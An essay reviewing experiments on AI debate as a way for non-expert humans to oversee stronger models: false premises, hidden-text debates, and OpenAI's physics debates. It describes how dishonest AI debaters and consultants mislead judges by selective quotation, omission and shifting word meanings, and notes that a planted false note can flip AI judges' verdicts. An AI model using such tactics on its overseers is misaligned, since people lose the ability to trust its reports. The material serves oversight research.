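Some bad arguments contain no mistake in reasoning. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, an AI debater argued roughly that the United States didn't ban supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, because nobody had built a working supersonic airliner and a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false, since Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have found nothing wrong with the argument.

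The argument passes Johnson and Blair's acceptability test because the test depends on what the audience accepts. Theorists have good reason to use this standard, since people often can't establish whether a premise is true. James Freeman, who wrote *Acceptable Premises*, points out that a false premise can still have exceptionally strong support, so someone who accepts it may be reasoning well. Johnson later added truth as a separate requirement. According to *Truth and Argument Evaluation*, he held that when a premise is acceptable but false, its falsity matters more. This correctly identifies what is wrong with the Concorde argument, but it doesn't help the judge, who would already have to know about Concorde.

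An opponent could help, and the first two steps of exposure should be easy, because a strong AI model can recall Concorde and mention it in one sentence. The third step is hard because the judge has to take one debater's word over the other's and over his own earlier belief.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, 3D printing of organs and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements to debate. Each false specific statement fits the false general one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft were never developed should find it plausible that the United States only researched them and gave up. Participants' general and specific beliefs matched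 about 67% of the time.

The five experiments had 507 participants in total, none of them experts. Each participant first chose between the two general statements, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate or a consultancy, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

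The main comparison rests on the 172 people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after:

| Condition | General belief beforehand | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
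| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, while four of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If the debates had just confused people into guessing, about half of those 38 would have switched.

Judges with a false general belief gained the most, but mainly because more of them started with the wrong specific answer. Of the 36 who did, 13 corrected it (36%). Among judges with a true general belief, 6 of the 18 who started with the wrong answer corrected it (33%). A false general belief made a wrong first answer much more likely, but there is no sign that it made the answer harder to correct. These groups are small, and the beliefs were probably weak, since people had rarely thought about the topics.

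A separate experiment tested whether debate corrects the underlying premise or only the conclusion under discussion. Its 89 participants read a debate on one claim, such as one about the supersonic ban, and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. They answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. This is about what we would expect if the correction carried over, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the difference could also be chance.

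### A rule that removed ambiguity, and some doubtful questions

Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue one coherent position, consistent with the general statement on its side. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up agreeing with each other in different words. The rule excludes equivocation, so the experiment is a cleaner test of false premises.

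The rule probably also made the dishonest debater's job harder. Without it, that debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and argued that the American restriction wasn't really a "ban" because it covered only flights over land. Instead, the debater had to keep denying that working supersonic airliners existed, even though Concorde was a well-known counterexample.

Some of the wrong verdicts may come from flaws in the questions. The researchers wrote the statements, and no expert in the subjects checked them. The "false" statement about supersonic flight is that the United States paid for exploratory research in the 1970s and later shifted priorities after deciding that it wasn't viable. Much of this is true, since the government helped pay for Boeing's supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who picked this statement after a full debate may have had decent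 reasons.

### Confidence, voting and discussion

Judges became more confident in both conditions, but consultancy raised confidence more (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for debate) without improving accuracy. After a debate, more confident judges were more often right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of verdicts were right before any discussion, but 75% were right among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer who relied on them would have to discard or recheck most of the others.

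Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They took the individual verdicts that 216 people in the debate and discussion experiments gave before any discussion. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each group. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

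Voting helps if judges make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.6 this gives about 65%, but with p = 0.4 it gives only 35%. So a vote can reduce accuracy when most judges share a false belief. In the experiment, groups where most members started with a true general belief reached 83.3% after the debate, while groups where most started with a false one reached 41.7%. Adding judges would not fix this unless the new judges believed something different.

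Discussion did not improve accuracy. In one discussion experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before discussion and 62.2% after, though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a version where each person discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

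This differs from the mock jury experiment by Salerno and colleagues, in which discussion helped jurors tell a good study from a bad one. One possible reason is that a juror who understands why a study needs a control group can explain it to the others. But if nobody in the chat knew whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, had ever produced fusion energy, nobody could tell the others.

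AI judges responded less predictably to debate. Carro and colleagues instructed two models to hold false general beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions. AI judges that gather their own evidence can still be misled. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that one false note attributed to an authority could overturn up to 40% of such a judge's correct verdicts.

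### Claims about COVID-19

People usually have stronger opinions about a pandemic they lived through than about mirror molecules. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to assess 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite sources. Judges could ask questions in each of three rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

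| Condition | Judges' views | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points. The paper's headline result, a 15.2-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges, is the gap between their final scores in debate and consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy lowering their scores. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which wasn't significant. When Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change in the published version, judges still scored 4 to 10 points higher overall with debate than with consultancy.

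The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views can't have caused most of their mistakes. One of the claims is that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Someone who strongly believes in masks might reject this, and someone who distrusts them might accept it for a bad reason. Splitting judges by general belief is therefore a weaker test of false premises than it looks.

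Confidence in the first answer is more informative. In debates, judges who were wrong but had low confidence corrected themselves 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for those with moderate confidence and 33.3% for those with strong confidence. An opponent's correction seems to work least well on the false beliefs that judges hold most firmly. Carro and colleagues found a small, non-significant difference in the same direction.

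Debate also left judges with a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Debaters mostly relied on evidence. Two language models classified the transcripts and found that debaters cited conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims. Debaters used a strategy labelled "inconsistencies/fallacies", which presumably means pointing these out, on only 7 or 8% of claims. They may have little reason to name a fallacy when the dispute is about facts.

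### Correcting false beliefs or protecting true ones

It is tempting to conclude that debate corrects false premises because the opponent can name them. Against this, 39 of the 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment (42%) were still wrong after reading six speeches, half of them in favour of the truth. In the COVID-19 debates, 30% of verdicts were wrong. Counting how many judges changed their minds in each direction helps to decide between the two readings:

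| Experiment | Condition | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both experiments, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, even though a debate always includes someone arguing for the truth and a consultancy does only half the time. Debate did better because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. An opponent who points out a false premise seems to be good at stopping a judge from adopting it, but much worse at changing the judge's mind once the judge believes it.

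The results of the COVID-19 consultancies may explain why. When a judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 45% in debates. A correction is usually enough if nobody disputes it, but in a debate the dishonest debater disputes it immediately, and the judge has to decide which of two confident speakers has the facts right. Judges who start out right are also harder to move in a debate. A dishonest consultant talked 51% of them out of the right answer, while only 15% gave it up in debates.

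This fits Johnson and Blair's account better than Hamblin's. If an opponent only had to dispute a premise openly, most of the judges who were wrong should have changed their minds. Disputing the premise gives the judge a reason to doubt it, but a judge who can't check either side's claim may reasonably fall back on what he already thought. Some of the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates about a text also went wrong by trusting their intuition. We don't know how often the honest debaters named the false premise, so some of these failures may have happened at the first or second step.

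### Letting judges check the facts

An obvious remedy is to let judges look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this, though without a debate. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into.

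After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who weighed the evidence well should on average have become less confident in the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Another possible cause is that whatever misled the AI, such as a legal rule with an obscure exception, also misled people searching the web.

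The participants' explanations support the first interpretation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to turn up a problem. Experts thought that only 39% of the AI's suggested questions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer, so finding nothing wrong was weak evidence that the answer was right. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

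An opponent could make such a search more useful by telling the judge where to look. A preliminary experiment with 192 people offers weak evidence for this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes it in full. Participants questioned an AI model about difficult topics, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who had read both arguments were more often right when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

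Recchia and colleagues also warn that in real debates about an AI system's answers, judges who know or can guess which answer the system gives when asked directly may lean towards it before the debate starts. Experimenters can remove this bias by assigning the two sides and hiding the system's own view. A company checking its own model may not be able to do this, especially if the question is whether the model is safe and everyone knows what it would say.

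## Missing and selective evidence: debates about a text the judge cannot read

If one debater says that Concorde flew and the other says it didn't, the judge has nothing to check either claim against. A debate about a written story partly solves this problem. The debaters can read the story and quote it, and software confirms that each quotation is exact. The judge sees only their arguments and the quotations. This prevents the debaters from inventing quotations, but they can still choose which lines the judge sees.

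### Debating a hidden story

The stories come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions, which most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the text and every reader got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one.

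Because the stories are fiction, judges can't use what they already know. In 91% of the human and AI sessions, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Each debater could quote 250 characters per turn, so together they could show the judge up to about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

This design comes close to the test that Irving and Askell asked for. The debaters' only advantage over the judge is that they have read the text. Any attentive adult could follow the reasoning, so the design is much better for studying missing evidence than for studying difficult arguments.

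### Arguments that didn't answer each other

The first experiment with these stories found no benefit from hearing both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for one answer in up to 500 characters and attach one to three excerpts. Then 194 people judged pairs of opposing arguments. Judges could search the story for 90 seconds while they read, so it wasn't fully hidden. For comparison, they judged some questions with only the story, and others with the story and the excerpts but no arguments.

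People did best with the excerpts and no arguments. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with excerpts, and 68% to 72% with excerpts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

One question was what showed that Si Pond, a retired space pilot, was humble. The correct answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed to a banquet where Pond received a gold watch, and accurately quoted a line about how he would have preferred something more tangible. But wanting a more useful reward isn't humility. Neither writer saw the other's argument, so nobody pointed this out to the judge.

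In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer that came with a longer argument or more excerpts, so a writer could gain votes just by adding material.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs replies. But in a follow-up that Michael and colleagues review, some of the same researchers added one round of rebuttal and still found no significant improvement. One round may be too few, because nobody can answer a false statement made in the rebuttal. Judges who can skim the story may also pay less attention to the debaters.

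### The spy and the invoice

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges completely, let them ask questions, and let each debate run until the judge chose to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges answered correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debate result was close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 92.5%, which allows for some questions having doubtful answers.

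Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less evidence. A consultant quoted an average of 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies also lasted longer.

In one of the published transcripts, for example, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. A consultant defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is exact and seems to settle the matter. But the consultant didn't mention that Pashkov later planted an invoice from the Cubans' room in a stolen car, or that the Cubans complained after their arrest that a "fat little Russian" had framed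 them.

The judge suspected an omission and asked what evidence someone might use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest but not the invoice or the complaint. The judge then asked for the story's opening and closing lines, which didn't help. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that "evidence could be being hidden here".

In the debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted the Cubans' complaint in the first speech. The judge misread the speech and was 70% sure of the wrong answer, so the honest debater pointed out the mistake and later quoted the line about the planted invoice. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer, partly because the dishonest debater hadn't contested the evidence. The researchers picked the example because it was striking, so it can't show how often an opponent makes this much difference.

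Hiding evidence well and finding it both take some skill. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story as human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition. It was also worse than people at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

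### Better AI debaters

AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech. A second model, which could not read the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate had three rounds.

In the main experiment, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect accuracy, perhaps because the opponent was already asking for the evidence that mattered.

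The paper's best-known finding, that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, is based mainly on evidence from AI judges. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters and found that AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In consultancies, however, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

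A smaller experiment with human judges supports the same conclusion. Judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the questions differed between experiments, and the models differed in more than persuasiveness. AI judges had also rated one of the weaker debaters much more persuasive than the other, yet human judges were about equally accurate with both, so AI judges' ratings are only a rough guide to what persuades people. Choosing the best of 16 speeches also optimizes a debater less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

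Persuasiveness may have helped here because quotations persuaded the judges, and the stronger debaters used longer quotations and invented fewer. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. This matches the earlier finding that people did best with excerpts alone. Arguments seem to help the dishonest debater more than the honest one, since the dishonest debater can use them to explain away the evidence.

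### Debates without a hidden text

Later work suggests that some of debate's advantage in these experiments came from hiding the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the judges couldn't see an article that the debaters had read, they were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but less accurate than when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, as in questions about mathematics and science, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate of this kind helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

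Human judges can still benefit from debate when there is no hidden text, as they did in Carro and colleagues' debates about unfamiliar technologies. One likely reason human and AI judges differ here is that an AI judge may already know most of what the debaters could tell it.

Hiding a text from the judge doesn't guarantee that debate will work. Judges of the detective story debates benefited little, perhaps because Liu and colleagues didn't allow new evidence in the rebuttals, so an opponent who noticed an omission at that stage couldn't fill it in. These debates also differed from those about QuALITY stories in other ways, so this rule may not be the main reason for the low accuracy.

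### What went wrong in the failed debates

Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often several per debate. Michael and colleagues had 24 such debates, and Khan and colleagues' percentages imply 57. This table lists the main causes, the step of exposure that failed for each, and the closest category in the theories of fallacy. A dash means the researchers didn't use that category for debates.

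| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Step that failed | Closest theoretical category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | Finding or explaining | Insufficient premises |
| Honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% | Finding or explaining | Unanswered objection |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | – | 26% | Explaining | None |
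| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% | Explaining | None |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – | Explaining | None |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% | Explaining | Unclear wording |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% | Judge's recognition | None |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% | Judge's recognition | False premise the judge believes |
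| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% | – | Judge's recognition | None |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | – | Judge's recognition | Appeal to emotion |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | – | Unclear | Possibly equivocation |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | – | 2% | Judge's recognition | Invalid inference |

Very little of this falls under a named fallacy. Rhetoric and slight differences in meaning each played a part in two of Michael and colleagues' 24 debates, and it isn't clear that any of these debates contained a textbook fallacy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an invalid leap of logic by the judge, not a debater, contributed to only one wrong verdict.

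But the tables don't show that fallacies were rare. The tags describe why the judge went wrong, not flaws in the dishonest debater's argument. If a dishonest debater used a straw man and the honest one ignored it, a researcher would probably have recorded the honest debater's failure to answer the opponent. The tables also leave out most fallacies that the honest debater exposed, because those debates would usually have ended in the right verdict.

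They are better evidence about where exposure fails. With Khan and colleagues' AI debaters, exposure mostly failed before the judge had to recognise anything. With Michael and colleagues' human debaters, the researchers tagged mistakes by the judge much more often than mistakes by the honest debater. Part of this difference probably comes from the set-up. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, so their judges couldn't stop early, and they chose judges partly for the quality of their explanations.

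The most common tag, poor use of evidence, combines two of the three steps. An honest debater may have missed the decisive passage, or noticed it and used the space for something else. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often repeated old quotations instead of presenting new ones, but it isn't always possible to tell from the transcripts whether a debater missed the passage or left it out.

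Damer's test suggests that judges will notice when a debater doesn't answer an objection, as the judge in the Pashkov debate did. But in about a fifth of Michael and colleagues' failed debates, the honest debater was the one who didn't reply, so a judge who applies the test there will favour the wrong answer.

### Why an omission doesn't show

A judge can compare a straw man with what the opponent said, but has nothing to compare an omission with. The consultant in the Pashkov case quoted the story exactly and drew a natural but false conclusion, and the transcript would have looked much the same if the conclusion had been true. The ten discussion rules don't help much either. The standpoint rule forbids misrepresenting the other party, but the story's author isn't a party to the discussion.

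A judge who sees no evidence against an answer may conclude that none exists. This is an argument from ignorance, so the drug test calculation applies here too, with the same even odds and 5% false alarm rate. If a judge's questions would get a dishonest consultant to reveal the damaging passage only 30% of the time, a judge who finds nothing damaging should be about 58% sure that the answer is right. If someone who has read the story would point out the passage 90% of the time, the judge should be about 90% sure when they point out nothing.

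Michael and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants because a claim gains some support when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

Two experiments give a rough estimate of how much an opponent helps the judge. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. About 48 of the 96 consultants were dishonest, so this happened in roughly 27% of dishonest consultancies. An honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in 11 of the 154 debates, or 7%. The same calculation with Khan and colleagues' figures gives about 33% and 8%. The two error categories aren't quite equivalent, but the difference in rates is large and similar in both experiments.

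A persistent judge can sometimes uncover omitted evidence that an opponent would have pointed out in a debate. In one consultancy, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body adapted to another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted the words "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge kept asking for the text on either side of this quotation and learned that high pay had attracted few people to work on harsh planets, so a law let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings. This pointed to the right answer, which was efficient labour and reduced sentences.

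Michael and colleagues call this success atypical. Their participants had also learned how to deflect such questions. A dishonest consultant could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or act helpful to avoid suspicion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

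### When an opponent doesn't help

An opponent can't fill in an omission if the judge doesn't wait for a reply. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the question was whether Robert, an artificially created superhuman, felt any emotion about killing Peter, a scientist who had helped create him. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic". The judge ended the debate there and chose the wrong answer with 70% confidence. The honest debater had no chance to explain that the second quotation came from before the killing. A minimum number of rounds would prevent this kind of mistake with little downside.

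It is harder to make a judge take in evidence that is already in the transcript. Michael and colleagues' judges missed a clear argument in 9 of the 24 failed debates. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a related problem in some AI judges, which ruled for one side when the evidence was mixed, although their instructions allowed a more neutral verdict. In most of these cases the judge had already listed the contrary evidence in its own words, so finding that evidence for it would not have been enough. Two of the models had listed it less than half the time.

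Some evidence is also too spread out to quote, as when the right answer depends on a character's behaviour throughout a story. In Khan and colleagues' failed debates, 26% of the right answers were hard to demonstrate with quotations. Michael and colleagues expect the same difficulty with expert intuition and other knowledge that people build up from many examples. A dishonest debater can quote one vivid line that points the other way, and the honest debater then needs a paragraph to explain why it is unrepresentative.

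All of these results also depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. An opponent could object, but the judge would again have to choose between the two debaters' accounts of the facts.

Verified quotations may be less useful when the source is a whole scientific literature than when it is a short story, where one quoted detail, such as an invoice, can settle the question. If 200 trials have tested a drug and 40 of them found a benefit, a dishonest debater can accurately quote several of the 40. The opponent can quote several of the other 160, but the judge will then have seen a handful of real results on each side. He needs to know what proportion of the trials found a benefit, and he can't learn that from quotations of individual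 trials.

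## Shifting meanings: the iceberg debates at OpenAI

In the debates about hidden stories, the judge lacked evidence. A team at OpenAI had earlier studied the opposite case, in which the judge can see the whole problem but doesn't understand the subject. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's experiments in the second half of 2019, in which people debated physics puzzles. The team often encountered arguments that depended on an ambiguous phrase, whose meaning the dishonest debater could change as soon as someone challenged it.

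### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The team wanted to know how a layperson can get correct answers from an expert, since paying a physicist for answers that look good also rewards lazy and wrong ones.

Their puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for puzzles that had one correct answer but no quick, decisive argument for it, and that intelligent judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but the debaters couldn't convincingly explain why.

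At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned for workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the transcripts. These workers tended to rush. The team then tried very able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

The team then set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Even the judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates, who were right 88% of the time, would have missed it. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. A high target also let them reject a bad format quickly, without collecting enough verdicts for a statistical comparison.

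### Evasion and structured rounds

Free-text debate failed largely because the honest debater couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand the question and asking a new one. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best points.

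Beth Barnes, who led much of this work, doubted that better reading would have solved the problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, she said that if two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know, so the format should use their knowledge.

The team therefore divided debates into structured rounds. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims totaling at most 250 characters, then has another 250 characters for objections to the other side's argument. The other debater can concede an objection or challenge it. A challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the final round.

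The write-up illustrates this with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine, including five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. The next round covers only the numbers up to 10, and the round after that only those between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater can no longer change the subject, and the judge has very little left to check.

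But judges now saw each claim with much of its context removed, which made it easier for a debater to say something ambiguous.

### What an iceberg displaces

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

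Made-up figures show what is wrong with this. Suppose the tub is full to the brim, and the ice weighs 900 kilograms and takes up about 1,000 litres. The bubble holds 200 litres of air and is entirely under water. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres, of which 700 are ice and 200 are air. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are submerged. The ice does displace more water than before, but the total is still 900 litres, so the water level stays the same.

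| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 700 litres | 900 litres | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice and any air inside it | 900 litres | 900 litres | False | Would follow |

The whole argument fails under either meaning, but the dishonest debater only has to defend half of it at a time. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" meant the ice, which clearly sits lower in the water. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" includes the air, and that an object that displaces more water must make a full tub overflow.

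The honest debater can try to point out the switch. Barnes and colleagues give an example of such an objection, which is about 220 characters long and nearly fills the space allowed. To follow it, the judge has to remember how the phrase was used in an earlier round, compare that with its use in this one, and understand why spilling depends on the total. The team found that such objections didn't work reliably.

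Asking the dishonest debater to pick a meaning can also fail, because an argument often has more than two possible meanings. The "displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. After clearing up one ambiguity, the debater can still use the others. The judge also can't rule against anyone who speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will do so too.

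### Why such an old fallacy survived

This is equivocation, a standard textbook fallacy that Aristotle described. It also resembles what the philosopher Nicholas Shackel called "motte and bailey", in which a speaker asserts a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and returns to the bold one afterwards. The name comes from a type of medieval castle whose occupants lived in the bailey, which was pleasant but hard to defend, and withdrew to a tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked.

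Textbook examples are much easier to catch because they show both meanings together. In the argument that death is happiness because both are the end of life, the reader can compare the two uses of "end". In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater chooses a meaning for the phrase only after the honest debater has objected. A judge who reads only the final round therefore sees the phrase used correctly, in one sense.

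The two senses of "iceberg" are also very close. An iceberg with its bubble is almost the same object as one without it, whereas "end" as stopping and "end" as purpose are plainly different ideas. Aristotle blamed many mistakes of this kind on small differences in meaning.

His division between fallacies of language and other fallacies suggested that a judge who knows the language could confirm a double meaning once someone stated both senses. That prediction does badly here because the fault is in the wording but checking it takes physics. Anyone can see that "the iceberg" might or might not include the air, but only someone who knows how floating works can see that the difference ruins the argument.

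Aristotle's advice on ambiguity would even have helped the dishonest debater. In the *Topics*, he described an answerer who agrees to an ambiguous statement and then sees the questioner use it in another sense. He advised the answerer to reply that he had meant something else. This is reasonable if the answerer is telling the truth, but the judge of an AI debate can't tell whether a debater who says this is.

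### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave this up because an opponent can ask about endlessly many things. The solution came from Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

The team called this cross-examination. The questions go to a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent wrote the phrase. Because the copy predates any later attack on the argument, its answer can't be tailored to that attack. The question and the answer are limited to 200 characters each. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

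In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air under water or only to the ice. What happens next depends on the reply:

- **Only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases, and objects that the water spills over only if the total increases.
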